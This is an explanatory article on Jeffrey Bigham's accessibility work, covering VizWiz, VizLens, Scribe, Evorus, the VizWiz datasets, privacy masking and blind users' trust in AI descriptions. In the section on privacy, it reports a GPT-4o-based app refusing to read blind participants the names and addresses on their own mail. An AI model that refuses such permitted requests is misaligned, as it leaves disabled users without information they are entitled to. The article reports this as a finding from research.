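# Jeffrey Bigham on what AI can and cannot do for people with disabilities

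## Who Bigham is and the general argument about AI and disability

Jeffrey Bigham is a computer scientist who builds software for people with disabilities, much of it for people who are blind. He is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University, in its institutes for human-computer interaction and language technologies, and he also works at Apple as Director of Human-Centered Machine Learning. When he started, in the 2000s, computers could seldom tell what was in a photograph, so some of his early systems sent blind people's questions to human helpers over the internet. His later systems use machine learning for more of that work. In articles, talks and one much-quoted blog post, he has argued about what disabled people can expect from AI and why everyone else should pay attention to their experience with it.

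Accessibility is the degree to which people with disabilities can use a product, a place or information. A blind person usually uses a computer with a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud or sends its contents to a braille display. The screen reader depends on accessibility metadata, the labels and structure in an app's code that identify each button and field. For images, it depends on alt text, a written description that someone has to add. Developers and authors often leave these out, which leaves the screen reader with little or nothing to read.

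One remedy is to ask a person. Crowd workers do small jobs online, usually paid by the task, on marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A crowd-powered system is software that sends them part of its work while the user waits. In one such system, Bigham's VizWiz, a blind person took a photo and spoke a question about it, and sighted workers answered.

Bigham studied at Princeton, took his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2009 and taught at the University of Rochester before moving to Carnegie Mellon. By 2019 he was setting up a research group at Apple on machine learning and accessibility. Apple sells some of this technology, including Screen Recognition, an iPhone feature that identifies what is on an app's screen when the developer has left out the labels, so Bigham has a professional interest in its success.

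The language used at his two employers also conflicts slightly. Apple describes human-centered machine learning as AI that adds to human capabilities instead of replacing them. Yet in an undated profile, Bigham listed "transitioning crowd-powered systems to automation" first among his current projects, with computer vision being added to VizWiz and speech recognition to Scribe, a captioning system. The two descriptions are compatible if the human in "human-centered" is the user, because a better VizWiz lets a blind person do more even though it replaces the crowd workers who used to answer the questions.

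### People with disabilities as early adopters

Bigham works on accessibility because he sees the field as "a window into the future", according to the notice for a recent talk at MIT, *Revisiting 7 Grand Challenges in Accessibility*. In his view, people with disabilities are often the earliest adopters of AI, so their experience shows what other people can expect.

The reasoning behind the claim about timing is presumably that a blind person may gain a good deal from software that names the can in their hand, even if it is sometimes wrong, while a sighted person gains almost nothing from it. A blind person therefore has a reason to start using it while it is still bad.

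By 2011 Bigham was making the argument with Richard Ladner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, but about help from people rather than AI. They pointed out that disabled people had been crowdsourcing for generations, though technology companies were then treating it as new. Blind people found readers for their letters, and deaf people found interpreters, such as members of their congregation who knew some sign language. Agencies later took over much of this work, partly because friends and family no longer wanted to double as helpers, and partly because trained people often did it better. From the 1970s a deaf person could type to a relay operator, who spoke the words to a hearing person on the telephone and typed back the reply. By 2011 video relay services could usually connect a caller to a sign language interpreter within seconds, a speed that mainstream crowdsourcing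 rarely matched.

Ladner's *Design for User Empowerment* gives a neater example of the same thing. In the early 1970s, deaf people attached surplus Western Union teletypewriters to modems and began texting friends around the country, decades before most people had a word for it.

Bigham and Ladner thought the mainstream could learn practical lessons from this. Suppose a VizWiz user asks about the dosage on a pill bottle. Several careful workers who can't read the label might skip the job before a less careful one answers it, and the user then has to decide how much to trust that answer. The label may also show the user's name and address. Sign language interpreters had faced similar problems long before, and their professional code required them to keep information confidential and take only work they were competent to do. Anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk had no equivalent. Bigham and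 Ladner also expected users to face the new difficulty of choosing between human and artificial sources of help that differ in cost, speed, accuracy and privacy.

In 2018 Bigham and Patrick Carrington explicitly applied the argument to AI in a paper called *Learning from the Front*. Disabled people had decades of experience with human helpers, and institutions of their own, to pass on. Their experience with AI may still be instructive, but it is of a different kind, because they were early customers of a technology that other people had mostly designed and had to find out its faults by using it.

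The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) provides figures from outside Bigham's research that allow a rough check of the claim about timing. Among the participants, 44% of disabled people used AI for visual descriptions, compared with 26% of nondisabled people. The gap was much smaller for AI captions, at 43% and 39%. Most participants in both groups used voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa. This supports a narrower version of the claim, that disabled people lead where AI stands in for a sense they lack. The figures don't show who started first, because they count users at only one time. The small gap in captions could mean that nondisabled people have caught up, as Bigham would predict, or that disabled people never had much of a lead.

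The claim about learning from early adopters is harder to test, and is probably stronger in some cases than others. A blind person often can't check an AI description by looking at the picture, as a sighted person can, and has to decide how far to trust it. So other people are likely to learn most from blind users' experience in situations where they can't easily check either, such as relying on a summary of documents they have no time to read.

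### The "AI autumn"

Bigham's other general argument is about what kind of AI work is worth doing. AI research has gone through several "winters", periods when funding and progress stalled after inflated promises, and in 2019 some people expected another. Bigham predicted something milder in a blog post titled *The Coming AI Autumn*, which The Next Web's *Autumn is coming* (2019) quotes at length. He wrote that hype was "deflating all around us" and would leave behind "a rich harvest of human-centered technical work".

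Bigham reasoned that powerful machine learning increasingly came in libraries any competent programmer could use, so the scarce skill would be finding a problem "important enough to matter" and "narrow enough" for a specific method to work well. He thought developers should start with the human side of a project, but too often left it until late.

"Hype deflates when humans are considered," Bigham wrote, in a passage that Jack Clark quoted in the newsletter *Import AI 142*. He used self-driving cars as an example. Software that only drives does not replace a human driver, who also finds the passenger, buys petrol, makes sure a drunk passenger is safe and walks an elderly one into the hospital.

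Others shared the forecast. Bill Bennett, summarising a BBC article of January 2020, reports that the roboticist Noel Sharkey also liked the term "AI autumn" and that several others agreed.

The harvest that Bigham's essay predicted has come. Two-thirds of the working participants in the study by the American Foundation for the Blind used AI at work, and 53% of the students used it to support their learning. The deflation it predicted did not come, and its advice to look for narrow problems soon became outdated, because large language models are general. A model that can also read images can describe a photograph, draft a letter and write a program, and nobody had to pick out each of those problems in advance and fit a method to it. Bigham has adjusted, and his recent biography gives the design of "responsible and useful experiences using generative AI" as his latest interest. Driverless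 cars have also done better than the essay's tone would suggest, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

The advice to start from the human side has held up better, I think because it never depended on the models being weak. Even with better models, someone still has to help the elderly passenger to the door.

### From old challenges to new ones

Bigham brought the two arguments together in a Stanford seminar called *Accessibility and the AI Autumn*. Class Central's outline lists "People with Disabilities as Early Adopters" directly before "Machine Learning Arcs and Cycles". He also makes both arguments in a series of talks on "grand challenges", and comparing an early one with a recent one shows how his expectations have changed.

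In the abstract of a 2019 talk at the University of Washington, Bigham described the goal of building machines that perceive, reason and understand as humans do as "hard and many years off". But he wrote that it was "increasingly possible to imagine" how AI might make the world accessible to people however they perceive, reason or understand. He called the challenges in this work "grand but practical" and illustrated them with projects on visual assistance for blind people, dyslexia detection, adaptive sports, live captioning and communication aids. He made the same point in the autumn essay, that useful work need not wait for human-like machines.

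The contrast no longer appears in the MIT abstract. In it, Bigham says accessibility needs systems that perceive the world and interpret it well enough to convey information in another form, and he proposes to gauge how far "rapid advances in AI" have brought the field. He also wants to look at the new challenges that appear "once some of the old challenges are solved". The abstract doesn't list the seven challenges or specify which he considers solved. Virginia Tech's *Spring 2026 CHCI@VT Distinguished Speaker* (2026) lists a version of the talk on 6 February 2026 with eight challenges in its title.

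### The objection from disability justice

The MIT abstract opens with "Accessibility poses a range of deep technical challenges." Jennifer Mankoff, an accessibility researcher at the University of Washington, and her co-authors come close to denying this in *AI Must Be Anti-Ableist and Accessible*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*. They write, "Accessible AI is ultimately a question of values, not technology." Ableism is the treatment of nondisabled people as the norm and of disabled people as lesser, and they argue that AI systems absorb and enforce it. For example, a fitness sensor fails to count wheelchair activity as exercise, and an app rejects a user's true height and weight as impossible for their age. Software can also detect signs of disability from mouse movements, which an employer or landlord could use to turn someone away. Better models alone won't prevent these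 harms, since detecting disability more accurately makes that kind of discrimination worse. They consider the most important step to be changing who builds, regulates and deploys AI.

In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that even well-meant assistive technology projects tend to treat disability as a deficit to fix, take nondisabled people's perceptions as the correct answer, and leave disabled people to supply data or comments after others have set the goals. ("Crip" is a slur that disabled activists and scholars have reclaimed.) Their strongest example is navigation systems for blind pedestrians, many of which define the best path as the widest open space because sighted designers think of objects as obstacles. Blind people often use those objects to tell where they are, so the open space can be the worse route even if the system's sensors work perfectly.

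Neither group names Bigham in its criticism. Mankoff and her co-authors write about AI in general, and many of their examples are systems that judge disabled people, which are not the kind Bigham builds. Tang and colleagues' criticism is closer to his work. They object to research that trains AI for blind people on sighted people's descriptions, and this applies to VizWiz, which relied on sighted workers' answers.

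Bigham's work offers a fair reply to the charge that he treats disabled people as passive. In 2011, he and Ladner argued that disabled people are experienced managers of other people's help and that the computer industry should learn from them. For *Accessible Crowdwork*, Zyskowski, Morris, Bigham and colleagues (2015) interviewed 17 people, some of them disabled crowd workers and some job coaches, and surveyed 631 adults with disabilities. They found that disabled people were already doing crowd work, but that the design of the tasks shut some of them out and could damage their reputations as workers. Bigham also supervised Cynthia Bennett, whose research draws on disability studies, at both Carnegie Mellon and Apple, according to a profile by the podcast TWIML.

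Bigham says less about who gets to build the technology. His argument treats disabled people as early adopters, who use what others have made. Ladner goes further, arguing that it is good for designers to engage with disabled people and better for disabled people to design and build the technology themselves.

Bigham and his critics collaborate on teaching accessibility. In *Teaching Accessible Computing*, a free online textbook now in its second edition, Oleson, Ko and Ladner argue that future software engineers rarely learn about accessibility and so can't find or fix the defects they create. Bigham is the sole author of the chapter on artificial intelligence and machine learning, which, like the other course chapters, is meant to help lecturers add accessibility to an existing class. Mankoff co-wrote the chapter on teaching inclusively, which covers disabled students' place in the classroom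 as well as what the class learns about disability. A lecturer who uses only Bigham's chapter may train engineers who build better tools for disabled people, but Mankoff and her co-authors also want disabled people to be among those engineers and to lead some of them.

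## VizWiz: human answers to blind people's questions, and what software took over

In 2010, a blind person who wanted a phone to read printed text aloud could buy software for about $1,000. It worked on plain documents but often failed on product packaging, handwritten menus and street signs. Bigham and ten co-authors built VizWiz so that people could answer blind users' questions instead. In *VizWiz* (2010), Bigham, Jayant and colleagues explained that they wanted to find out what blind people would ask if someone could answer, and then try to automate the answers, rather than start with what software could already do and hope that it was good enough.

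### From the photo to the answer

VizWiz was an iPhone app that sent the user's photo and spoken question to a server. The server tried to turn the speech into text, then passed the photo, the text and the recording to crowd workers on Mechanical Turk. The phone read out their answers as they came in.

The hard part was getting answers quickly, because a job on Mechanical Turk normally sits in a list until a worker chooses it. VizWiz therefore started recruiting workers when the user began to take a photo. Taking the photo, recording the question and sending them took 78 seconds on average. The researchers' recruiting program, quikTurkit, used that time to post up to 64 times as many jobs as it needed, since only a fraction would attract a worker within the first few minutes. Each job had three questions. Workers who arrived early practised on old questions, and any new question went to the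 front of the queue.

Eleven blind iPhone users tried VizWiz for a week and asked 82 questions. They waited an average of 133 seconds for a first answer, and each question cost about seven cents for an average of 3.3 answers. Much of the delay came from poor photos and recordings. The speech recogniser got only 13 of the 82 questions right, so workers usually had to listen to the recording, and 27 of the questions couldn't be answered from the photo. When the photo was good and the recogniser worked, the first answer took 67 seconds. In a one-day follow-up with three of the participants, the researchers kept about eight workers on hand, and the average wait fell to 27 seconds. Keeping the workers available cost $4.67 an hour, which is expensive for one user but would be affordable if a few hundred shared it.

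The first answer was correct for 71 of the 82 questions, and every question had a correct answer by the third. These figures are a little generous, because the researchers also counted an answer as correct if it accurately explained why the photo was unusable, for example because it was too blurry. Extra answers could also leave the user unsure which was right. When one participant asked for an oven's temperature setting, one worker thought it looked like 425 degrees but found the image hard to see, and two others said 400 and 450.

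### What blind people asked

The researchers released a free version called VizWiz Social in May 2011 and paid the crowd workers themselves. Users could also send a question to friends by email, Facebook or Twitter. *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People* (Brady, Morris and colleagues, 2013) reports that 5,329 people asked 40,748 questions in the first year. By 2016 more than 10,000 users had asked more than 100,000 questions, according to *VizLens* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2016), a paper Bigham co-wrote about a later system.

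Brady, Bigham and their co-authors sorted a random sample of 1,000 questions by what the user wanted. Users wanted something identified in 41% of the questions, something described in 24%, and text read out in 17%. The remaining 17% were mostly recordings with no usable question. Food and drink were the subject of 28% of the photos. Few developers would have thought of some of the questions, such as what the sky looked like, how many lines a pregnancy test showed, or whether the user's girlfriend was attractive.

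Two raters judged that 68% of the questions needed an answer within ten minutes, though they often disagreed with each other and hadn't asked the users. Only 18% of the photos were free of faults in focus, lighting, framing or composition. People could often work around the faults, since someone who sees a pink bottle and the letters "Pept" can guess that it is Pepto-Bismol.

Workers could also help the user take a better photo. One user sent a picture of a packaged meal and asked how to cook it. The box was mostly out of the frame, so a worker explained which way to move. The next workers suggested that the instructions were probably on another side, and after more photos someone read them out. Each reply came quickly, but the exchange took over ten minutes. A worker on a live video call would have been faster, but VizWiz had avoided video partly because mobile connections in 2010 were too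 poor.

### The thermostat

Bigham used a similar case in the talk *Augmenting Vision for Accessibility*. A blind person had photographed a thermostat and wanted to know its setting. Software correctly identified the object as a thermostat, which the user already knew. The crowd workers couldn't read the setting either, but they said so in a way that let the user work it out.

The slides don't name the event or the date. The talk was probably the one Bigham gave on 17 July 2017, in a session about AI for accessibility on the programme of Microsoft's *Faculty Summit 2017* (2017). Microsoft released Seeing AI, an iPhone app that reads text aloud and describes people and scenes, on 12 July, according to Bishop's *Microsoft's new AI app describes the world for the visually impaired* (2017). That date would fit the talk's phrase "just a few days ago".

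One of several lessons Bigham drew from such cases was to supply what people want to know instead of what is easy to label. An object recogniser of the time received only the photo, so it could not determine that this user cared about the setting and not the object. Such software was usually tested on whether it named the object, and by that test "thermostat" was a success and the workers' answer was a failure.

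Brady and colleagues' figures support the lesson, with one qualification. In about a quarter of all the questions, the user asked what something was without giving any context. Software that names things therefore does meet a real need, as long as it can tell the user which soup is in a can and not just that the object is a can.

Another lesson was to use AI to strengthen what users do themselves, such as taking photos. The VizWiz team had tried this early on, after the first study, by adding phone software that warned users of a dark or blurry picture before they sent it and let them decide whether to retake it. They needed that choice because the software couldn't distinguish a badly lit photo from one of a black sheet taken to ask its colour. Practice alone seems to have helped only a little. Among the 25 heaviest users, average photo quality rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale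 over many months, a difference that could be due to chance.

### VizLens: people label once, software follows the finger

Users often asked VizWiz about microwaves and other appliances with flat, unmarked controls. A worker might reply that the stop button was in the middle of the bottom row, but the user still had to find it by touch on a smooth panel. Volunteers on a video call, like those on Be My Eyes, could guide the user's finger, but they would have to do it again each time the user cooked.

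VizLens, which Bigham built with Guo and others at Carnegie Mellon, needed human help only once per appliance. The user photographed the control panel and sent the picture to crowd workers. Some checked that the whole panel was visible and drew a box around it, and others marked and named each button. After that, the user pointed the phone at the panel and moved a finger over it, while software compared the live video with the labelled picture and spoke the name of the button under the finger. The software updated about eight times a second.

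VizLens only had to find one particular panel again, usually in the same room and similar light. This was much easier than interpreting an unfamiliar panel, which software in 2016 could not do reliably. The software picked out distinctive points in the labelled picture and the new one, calculated how the panel had shifted or tilted between them, and used the result to locate the fingertip on the labelled picture. People had already labelled the buttons, so the software did not need to understand what they were for. Three years later, in the "AI autumn" essay, Bigham recommended working on narrow problems of this kind.

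Ten blind and visually impaired people tried VizLens on a microwave. When it only named the button under their finger, they found and pressed the right button within 200 seconds in 41 of 50 attempts. When it also gave directions to the button, they succeeded in 49 of 50. A successful search took a little under a minute in either mode. The participants also completed 38 of 40 simulated cooking tasks, such as choosing a defrost setting, entering a time and pressing start.

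The experimenter had labelled the microwave for this study, so the results show how well the finger tracking worked when the labels were right. Guo and colleagues tested the crowd separately, on 120 photos that the participants had taken. Workers rejected 68 of them as incomplete or unclear, taking a little over two minutes for each. For the other 52, the crowd finished the labels in eight minutes on average, not counting the time users needed to get a usable photo. The labelling cost $1.15 per panel, and 99.7% of the buttons were labelled correctly. VizLens also needed panels with enough visual detail to match. It worked on a thermostat, a toaster and a printer, but failed completely on a fridge whose panel was too plain.

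An earlier experiment shows why it mattered which part of the work the software did. In LocateIt, a 2010 extension of VizWiz, a sighted helper outlined an object in a photo and the phone guided the user towards it with sounds. Seven participants used it to find a particular cereal box among 15. They took about as long as with a talking barcode scanner, but picked the right box first time in only 12 of 21 trials, whereas the scanner always led them to it. LocateIt's software had to recognise a box from its colours in blurred and tilted pictures, which it could not yet do reliably.

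### Handing over gradually: Scribe and Evorus

ROC HCI, the Rochester research group where VizWiz began, described the general idea as having people back up software that was fast and cheap but fragile. Scribe applied this idea to live captions for deaf and hard of hearing people. A professional stenographer cost more than $100 an hour, and speech recognition caught only about 40% of the words in real settings, according to a summary of *Legion Scribe*, by Lasecki, Kushalnagar and Bigham (2014). Scribe instead used three to five ordinary typists, who each caught 20 to 30% of the words, and software merged their overlapping fragments into captions in less than five seconds.

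Kushalnagar, Lasecki and Bigham (2013) found in *Accessibility Evaluation of Classroom Captions* that both deaf and hearing participants preferred the typists' combined captions to automatic captions and to a professional's, because the text flowed more evenly.

Bigham planned to add speech recognition as one more contributor, whose mistakes the typists could make up for. Evorus, a chat assistant he built with Ting-Hao Huang and Joseph Chee Chang, was the fullest test of that kind of handover from people to software. It was designed for general use rather than for disabled people, and the researchers recruited users through university mailing lists and social media. They measured how much work software could take over while people were still checking it.

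Crowd workers and chatbots both proposed replies to the user's message, and everyone voted on them. An upvote added 1 to a reply's score and a downvote subtracted 0.5. Evorus sent a reply once its score reached 0.4 times the number of active workers, so with five workers a reply needed a score of 2. Evorus could automate more of the work over time by learning which chatbots did well on which subjects, proposing old replies again when a similar message came in, and using a "vote bot" trained on past votes to cast some of the upvotes.

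The vote bot had to decide when it was confident enough to vote. Huang, Chang and Bigham, in *Evorus* (2018), worked this out from the points that they paid workers. A good automatic vote saved 600 points, and a bad one wasted about 889 on average, because it could send a poor reply and trigger payments to the people who had backed it. The expected saving per message was then:

expected saving = (true positive rate × 600) − (false positive rate × 889)

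The best threshold by this formula was a confidence of 0.65, and they chose 0.7 to be slightly safer. The formula counts only the money the system pays out, not the harm a bad reply does to the user. That harm is small in a chat about restaurants but could be serious for a blind person asking which pills are in a bottle. A system for that person would need a much higher threshold and would hand less of the work to software.

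Over about five months in 2017, 80 people held 281 conversations with Evorus. In the first phase, 12.44% of the replies sent to users were automated, and workers cast 13.81% fewer votes per message than in a period when the crowd did everything. The cost per message fell by 32.76%, from 21.1 to 14.2 cents. The two periods covered different months and different conversations, so some of that drop may have had nothing to do with automation.

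The chatbot with the highest acceptance rate in that phase ignored the conversation and picked stock phrases at random, such as a request for more details. Much of the early saving may therefore have come from small talk. Huang and colleagues concluded that automation did not make conversations worse. Outside raters scored conversations with automated replies slightly higher for satisfaction and comfort, but lower for clarity and responsiveness. The users' own ratings are weak evidence because only four people rated an automated conversation.

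Huang and colleagues expected assistants like Evorus to need a crowd for some time, with software taking over gradually. They thought a complete replacement would be hard to train because a general assistant has to cover so many subjects. Within a few years, large language models trained on far more text had replaced the crowd, and no one votes on a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. Phones and video-call services now also caption speech automatically, without typists.

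### The people who did the work

One VizWiz user asked the workers, "Are you guys getting paid to do this?", and felt bad about asking so many questions. They were paid, but very little. Half of the jobs in the 2010 study paid one cent for three questions, and the rest paid two or three cents. Workers took an average of 36 seconds per question, which works out to between 33 cents and a dollar an hour, when the US federal minimum wage was $7.25. This low pay partly explains the low price that made VizWiz look so much better than $1,000 software. By 2016 the VizLens team was paying what it calculated to be $9 to $13.50 an hour.

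Bigham sided with the workers in a short paper, *What's Hot in Crowdsourcing and Human Computation* (2015). He wrote that researchers too often treated workers as "interchangeable components" and then used statistics to get acceptable results from them. He thought this caused some of the bad work that researchers were trying to fix. A system that hides workers behind a programming interface, or keeps them apart so that their answers stay independent, also stops them from learning the job or asking what the user meant. VizWiz did some of this too. A worker saw one photo at a time from a stranger, and several participants in the first study complained that they couldn't talk to the person answering.

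Bigham wanted crowd work to interest workers and teach them something, with software eventually taking over the mundane parts. He listed both training crowd workers and automating the systems they worked on among his projects. These aims are compatible if workers move on to something better, but nothing in the projects ensured that they would. Much of the work VizWiz paid for was reading labels and naming products, which is mundane. Bigham and his co-authors had found that some crowd workers are disabled themselves, so automation that shortens the wait for blind users may also take income from disabled workers.

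### What software does now

VizWiz no longer answers questions. Bigham told the American Foundation for the Blind, in *VizLens and HALOS*, that "it became time to let it lapse" once others had turned its ideas into free and commercial services.

Software has since taken over most of what its workers did. A current AI model receives the question along with the photo, so it can look for a thermostat's setting instead of naming the thermostat. It can also read a label, pick out the cheapest salad on a menu, say whether a shirt matches a skirt, and explain that the box is out of the frame. A later free version of VizLens also replaced its crowd workers with text recognition, which finds the labels on a panel, as Guo explained in the University of Michigan's *New apps for visually impaired users provide virtual labels for controls*. This removes the cost and the wait for workers, but text recognition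 alone can't explain a button marked only with a symbol.

Services that offer human help have added AI while keeping their human helpers. Be My Eyes began by connecting blind people with sighted volunteers over video, and since 2023 it has also offered an AI describer built on OpenAI's models. Aira, which now offers AI descriptions too, employs trained interpreters who can stay on a call while someone finds an airport gate or fills in a form. A photo and a single answer were never enough for such tasks. AI assistants that accept live video are starting to compete for this work, but a trained interpreter can still notice a problem that the user didn't think to ask about.

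Neither service uses a crowd like VizWiz's. The helpers are now volunteers or trained staff, and this kind of help rarely comes from strangers paid a cent for three answers.

Human checking also comes later with an AI describer than it did in Evorus, where workers could stop a bad automated reply before the user saw it. A blind person using an AI describer gets the answer first and has to decide whether it is worth calling someone to check. That decision is easy when the answer is that the dial can't be read, and much harder when the answer is a wrong number stated confidently.

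## Blind people's photographs: private content, wrong answers and contested descriptions

VizWiz users' photos and questions were later used to train and test software. The service collected 72,205 questions over four years, and users agreed to share 48,169 of them anonymously. Danna Gurari, a computer scientist then at the University of Texas at Austin, worked with Bigham and six others to turn these into a public dataset for visual question answering, in which software answers questions about images. Earlier datasets mostly used clear photos from the web, with questions made up by crowd workers or software. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented the first dataset of questions from people who wanted to know the answers.

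### What the researchers removed and what remained

Crowd workers typed out the recordings so that nobody could recognise a voice, and the researchers re-saved the images to remove hidden data such as location. Workers then flagged 4,626 questions whose photos showed a face, a name, an address, a card number or something else that could identify the user. Two of the researchers checked the rest and removed another 2,693, because they knew of risks the workers had missed. For example, a restaurant menu can reveal the user's town, and the local library there may keep a list of its blind members. A further 7,477 questions, about half of all those removed, were cut because they had fewer than two words.

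The published dataset has 31,173 questions, each with a photo and ten new answers from crowd workers. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the workers replied that the photo was unsuitable or didn't contain the answer. A blind photographer can't look at the picture to check that it shows, for example, an expiry date. Most earlier datasets were built on the assumption that every question could be answered.

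Besides the poor photos, models had to handle spoken questions that could be rambling or cut off. One was just "oven set to thanks?" The answers were also a difficulty, because models of the time chose from a list of common answers, and only 824 of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz were among the 3,000 most common in the standard dataset.

An answer scored full marks if at least three workers had given it, and partial marks if only one or two had. Three leading models scored about 0.14 out of 1. The best of them reached 0.475 after further training on VizWiz, compared with 0.75 for people. About three-quarters of that improvement came from learning when to reply that a question was unanswerable. On questions that had an answer other than yes, no or a number, the same model improved only from 0.14 to 0.29.

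Those scores are now out of date. Current models are far better at reading and describing photos, and the test expects answers of one or two words, which doesn't suit chatbots that reply in paragraphs. Unanswerable questions have been a more persistent problem. Researchers in Copenhagen and Edinburgh surveyed blind and visually impaired people about what they needed, then tested 13 freely available models on tasks based on the replies, including some with pictures and videos that didn't contain enough information. Hildebrandt (2026) reports in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* that the models did best on simple questions with clear images, but didn't reliably decline to answer when there was too little evidence. The team presented the study in 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

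### When the private part is the answer

The filtering for the first dataset had removed the photos that would show what private information blind people share. A year later, Gurari, Bigham and their colleagues returned to those photos, marked each region that showed something private, and masked it before releasing the images. *VizWiz-Priv* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports 8,862 such regions in 5,537 images. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (2024), a paper on locating private content, reports that it appeared in over 10% of more than 40,000 VizWiz photos.

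Some of the private content was accidental, such as a face or a family picture in the background. But 1,403 of the images came with a question, and 62% of those questions were directly about the private content. People wanted to know what a letter said, which pills were in a bottle, or whether a pregnancy test was positive.

Hiding the private part of a photo therefore often hides the answer, which is a serious problem for a blind person who wants to know what a letter says. The masking matters little for research, because models trained on the masked images did about as well as models trained on the originals.

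Stony Brook Medicine's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025) describes a compromise called FiG-Priv, a system from Stony Brook University and two partner universities that conceals only high-risk details such as account numbers. Users can still find out how much a bill is, but not the number on their own bank card, which they might need to buy something online. The software also has to find private details before it can hide them, and the models tested for *BIV-Priv-Seg* had the most trouble with objects that were small or had no text on them.

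An AI model can create the same problem by refusing to read something. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It refused to read some participants the names or addresses on their correspondence, but read out salary details and full names on medical labels for others. A sighted person opening the same envelope would see the name. Refusing also does little to protect privacy, because the photo has already reached the company running the model.

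### A relative, a stranger or a company

Whether AI is more private than a human helper depends on who the helper is. For *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*, Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 blind and low-vision people in the United States who used generative AI. One woman used AI to check her photos for a bra hanging in the background before posting them, which she used to ask her mother or a friend to do. Another participant used to hand their phone to strangers when asking for directions, and worried about what the strangers might tap. Some used AI to interpret pregnancy tests and mammograms, despite AI's limited accuracy, to keep the results to themselves.

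The same people worried about what companies might do with the pictures. One man would not let AI process a photo taken at an expensive restaurant on a friend's birthday, because he thought he was under surveillance and could lose his disability benefits. Participants wanted software that processed images on the device, kept nothing afterwards and hid sensitive details. Processing on the device would avoid much of the masking problem, since the user could hear the whole letter without sending it to anyone. But a model small enough to run on a phone may make more mistakes than a large one on a company's servers.

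The American Foundation for the Blind's 2026 survey of 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled AI users seems to show the opposite. Participants tended to think humans were more private than AI, and 73% preferred a human to a chatbot for technical support that involved details such as an account number. But 60% of White participants and 52% of the others preferred a human even when nothing sensitive was involved, so privacy explains only part of the 73%. The survey question was also about a technical support worker, whereas Sharma and colleagues' participants were often avoiding a mother, a friend or a passer-by, whose opinion of them mattered more or whose honesty they couldn't judge.

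### What a mistake costs

Bigham argues that some errors do more harm than others, so assistive software must measure its confidence and express it well. A misread soup can and a misread medicine dose each count as one error in an accuracy score, so users can't learn from the score which answers are worth checking.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an app reads 100 labels, states 90% confidence each time, and gets 70 right, a user who believes the stated confidence expects 10 mistakes but gets 30.

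The effect on the user depends on the stakes. It makes sense to ask a sighted person when:

chance of error × cost of error > cost of checking

Suppose checking takes two minutes, and a misread cooking time ruins a meal that takes 15 minutes to replace. At the stated 10% chance of error, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so the user goes ahead without checking. At the true 30%, it is 4.5 minutes, and the user should have checked. The app's false confidence does harm in cases like this, where the decision is close. It makes no difference with the soup, which isn't worth checking at either figure, or with the medicine, which is worth checking at both.

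Besides being well calibrated, the app has to state higher confidence for its correct readings than for its wrong ones. If it read 70 of 100 labels correctly and stated 70% confidence for every one, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the user still wouldn't know which 30 it had misread.

### Explaining away a wrong caption

How software words its confidence also matters. For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind and visually impaired people use automatic captions for pictures on social media. The participants trusted the captions a great deal. When a caption didn't fit its post, they filled in details to reconcile the two instead of concluding that the caption was wrong.

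The researchers then tested different wordings online with 100 blind and visually impaired people. People were more likely to blame the caption for a mismatch when it stressed the chance of being wrong than when it stressed the chance of being right. "There is a 30% chance this is wrong" therefore seems to be a better warning than "I am 70% sure", though both give the same information.

Some users of newer tools blame themselves for bad answers. In a presentation from the American Foundation for the Blind (2024), one participant thought Be My AI, the AI describer in the Be My Eyes app, had confused left and right hands because the image hadn't uploaded properly. Another said, "If I get a bad response, I gave it a bad prompt." This is a reasonable guess for someone who has spent years hearing that their photos are blurred, but it means they may retake a picture several times when the model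 is at fault.

### Which errors people notice

Other researchers have since studied how blind people handle errors from multimodal models, which take both images and text. In a study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 20 participants used the team's app for two weeks and recorded 551 uses. The app described each photo, and participants could then ask questions about it. The descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 in the team's earlier study of an older captioning model. The model did much worse on follow-up questions. It answered 22.2% of the 626 questions incorrectly and declined to answer 10.8%. For questions about text and graphics, 34.6% of the replies contained at least one invented detail.

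Participants rated the app 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. That is reasonable for the descriptions but generous for the reading of labels, where a listener can't tell from the sound that a digit is wrong. The errors included a wrong address, wrong cooking times and a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recruited only experienced users, so beginners might be worse at spotting these errors. Models newer than GPT-4o probably make fewer mistakes, but if users check less often as a result, they could be more likely to miss the ones that remain.

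In *Harms of AI in Various Contexts*, the American Foundation for the Blind asked people whether mistakes by AI describers had ever hurt them or made their lives harder. In response, 91 disabled users and 15 nondisabled users described such harm. Based on how many people in each group used AI descriptions, that is roughly 19% of disabled users and 9% of nondisabled users. Yet disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to rate the descriptions "mostly accurate" (56.3% versus 46.4%), though they were less likely to give captions that rating (50.5% versus 58.5%).

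The foundation explains this by saying that disabled people are better able to detect errors in captions than in visual descriptions. This fits the figures, though the disabled group also included many sighted people, which makes the comparison less clear. The figures also count only the harms that people found out about. One participant asked for the directions on a tube of ointment and heard that they should "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". That error was easy to catch because ointment doesn't come in tablets, but a person who takes 200 mg instead of 100 mg because a label was misread may never find out.

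*Say It My Way*, a University of Maryland study by Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026), found both kinds of error in everyday use. The researchers introduced 11 blind people to ways of steering Be My AI's replies, such as asking for less detail, and then had them use it for ten days. The lab sessions and the ten days of use produced 418 interactions in total. One participant was told that a bag of salad had expired in February 2024 and knew it couldn't be that old. A few others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check.

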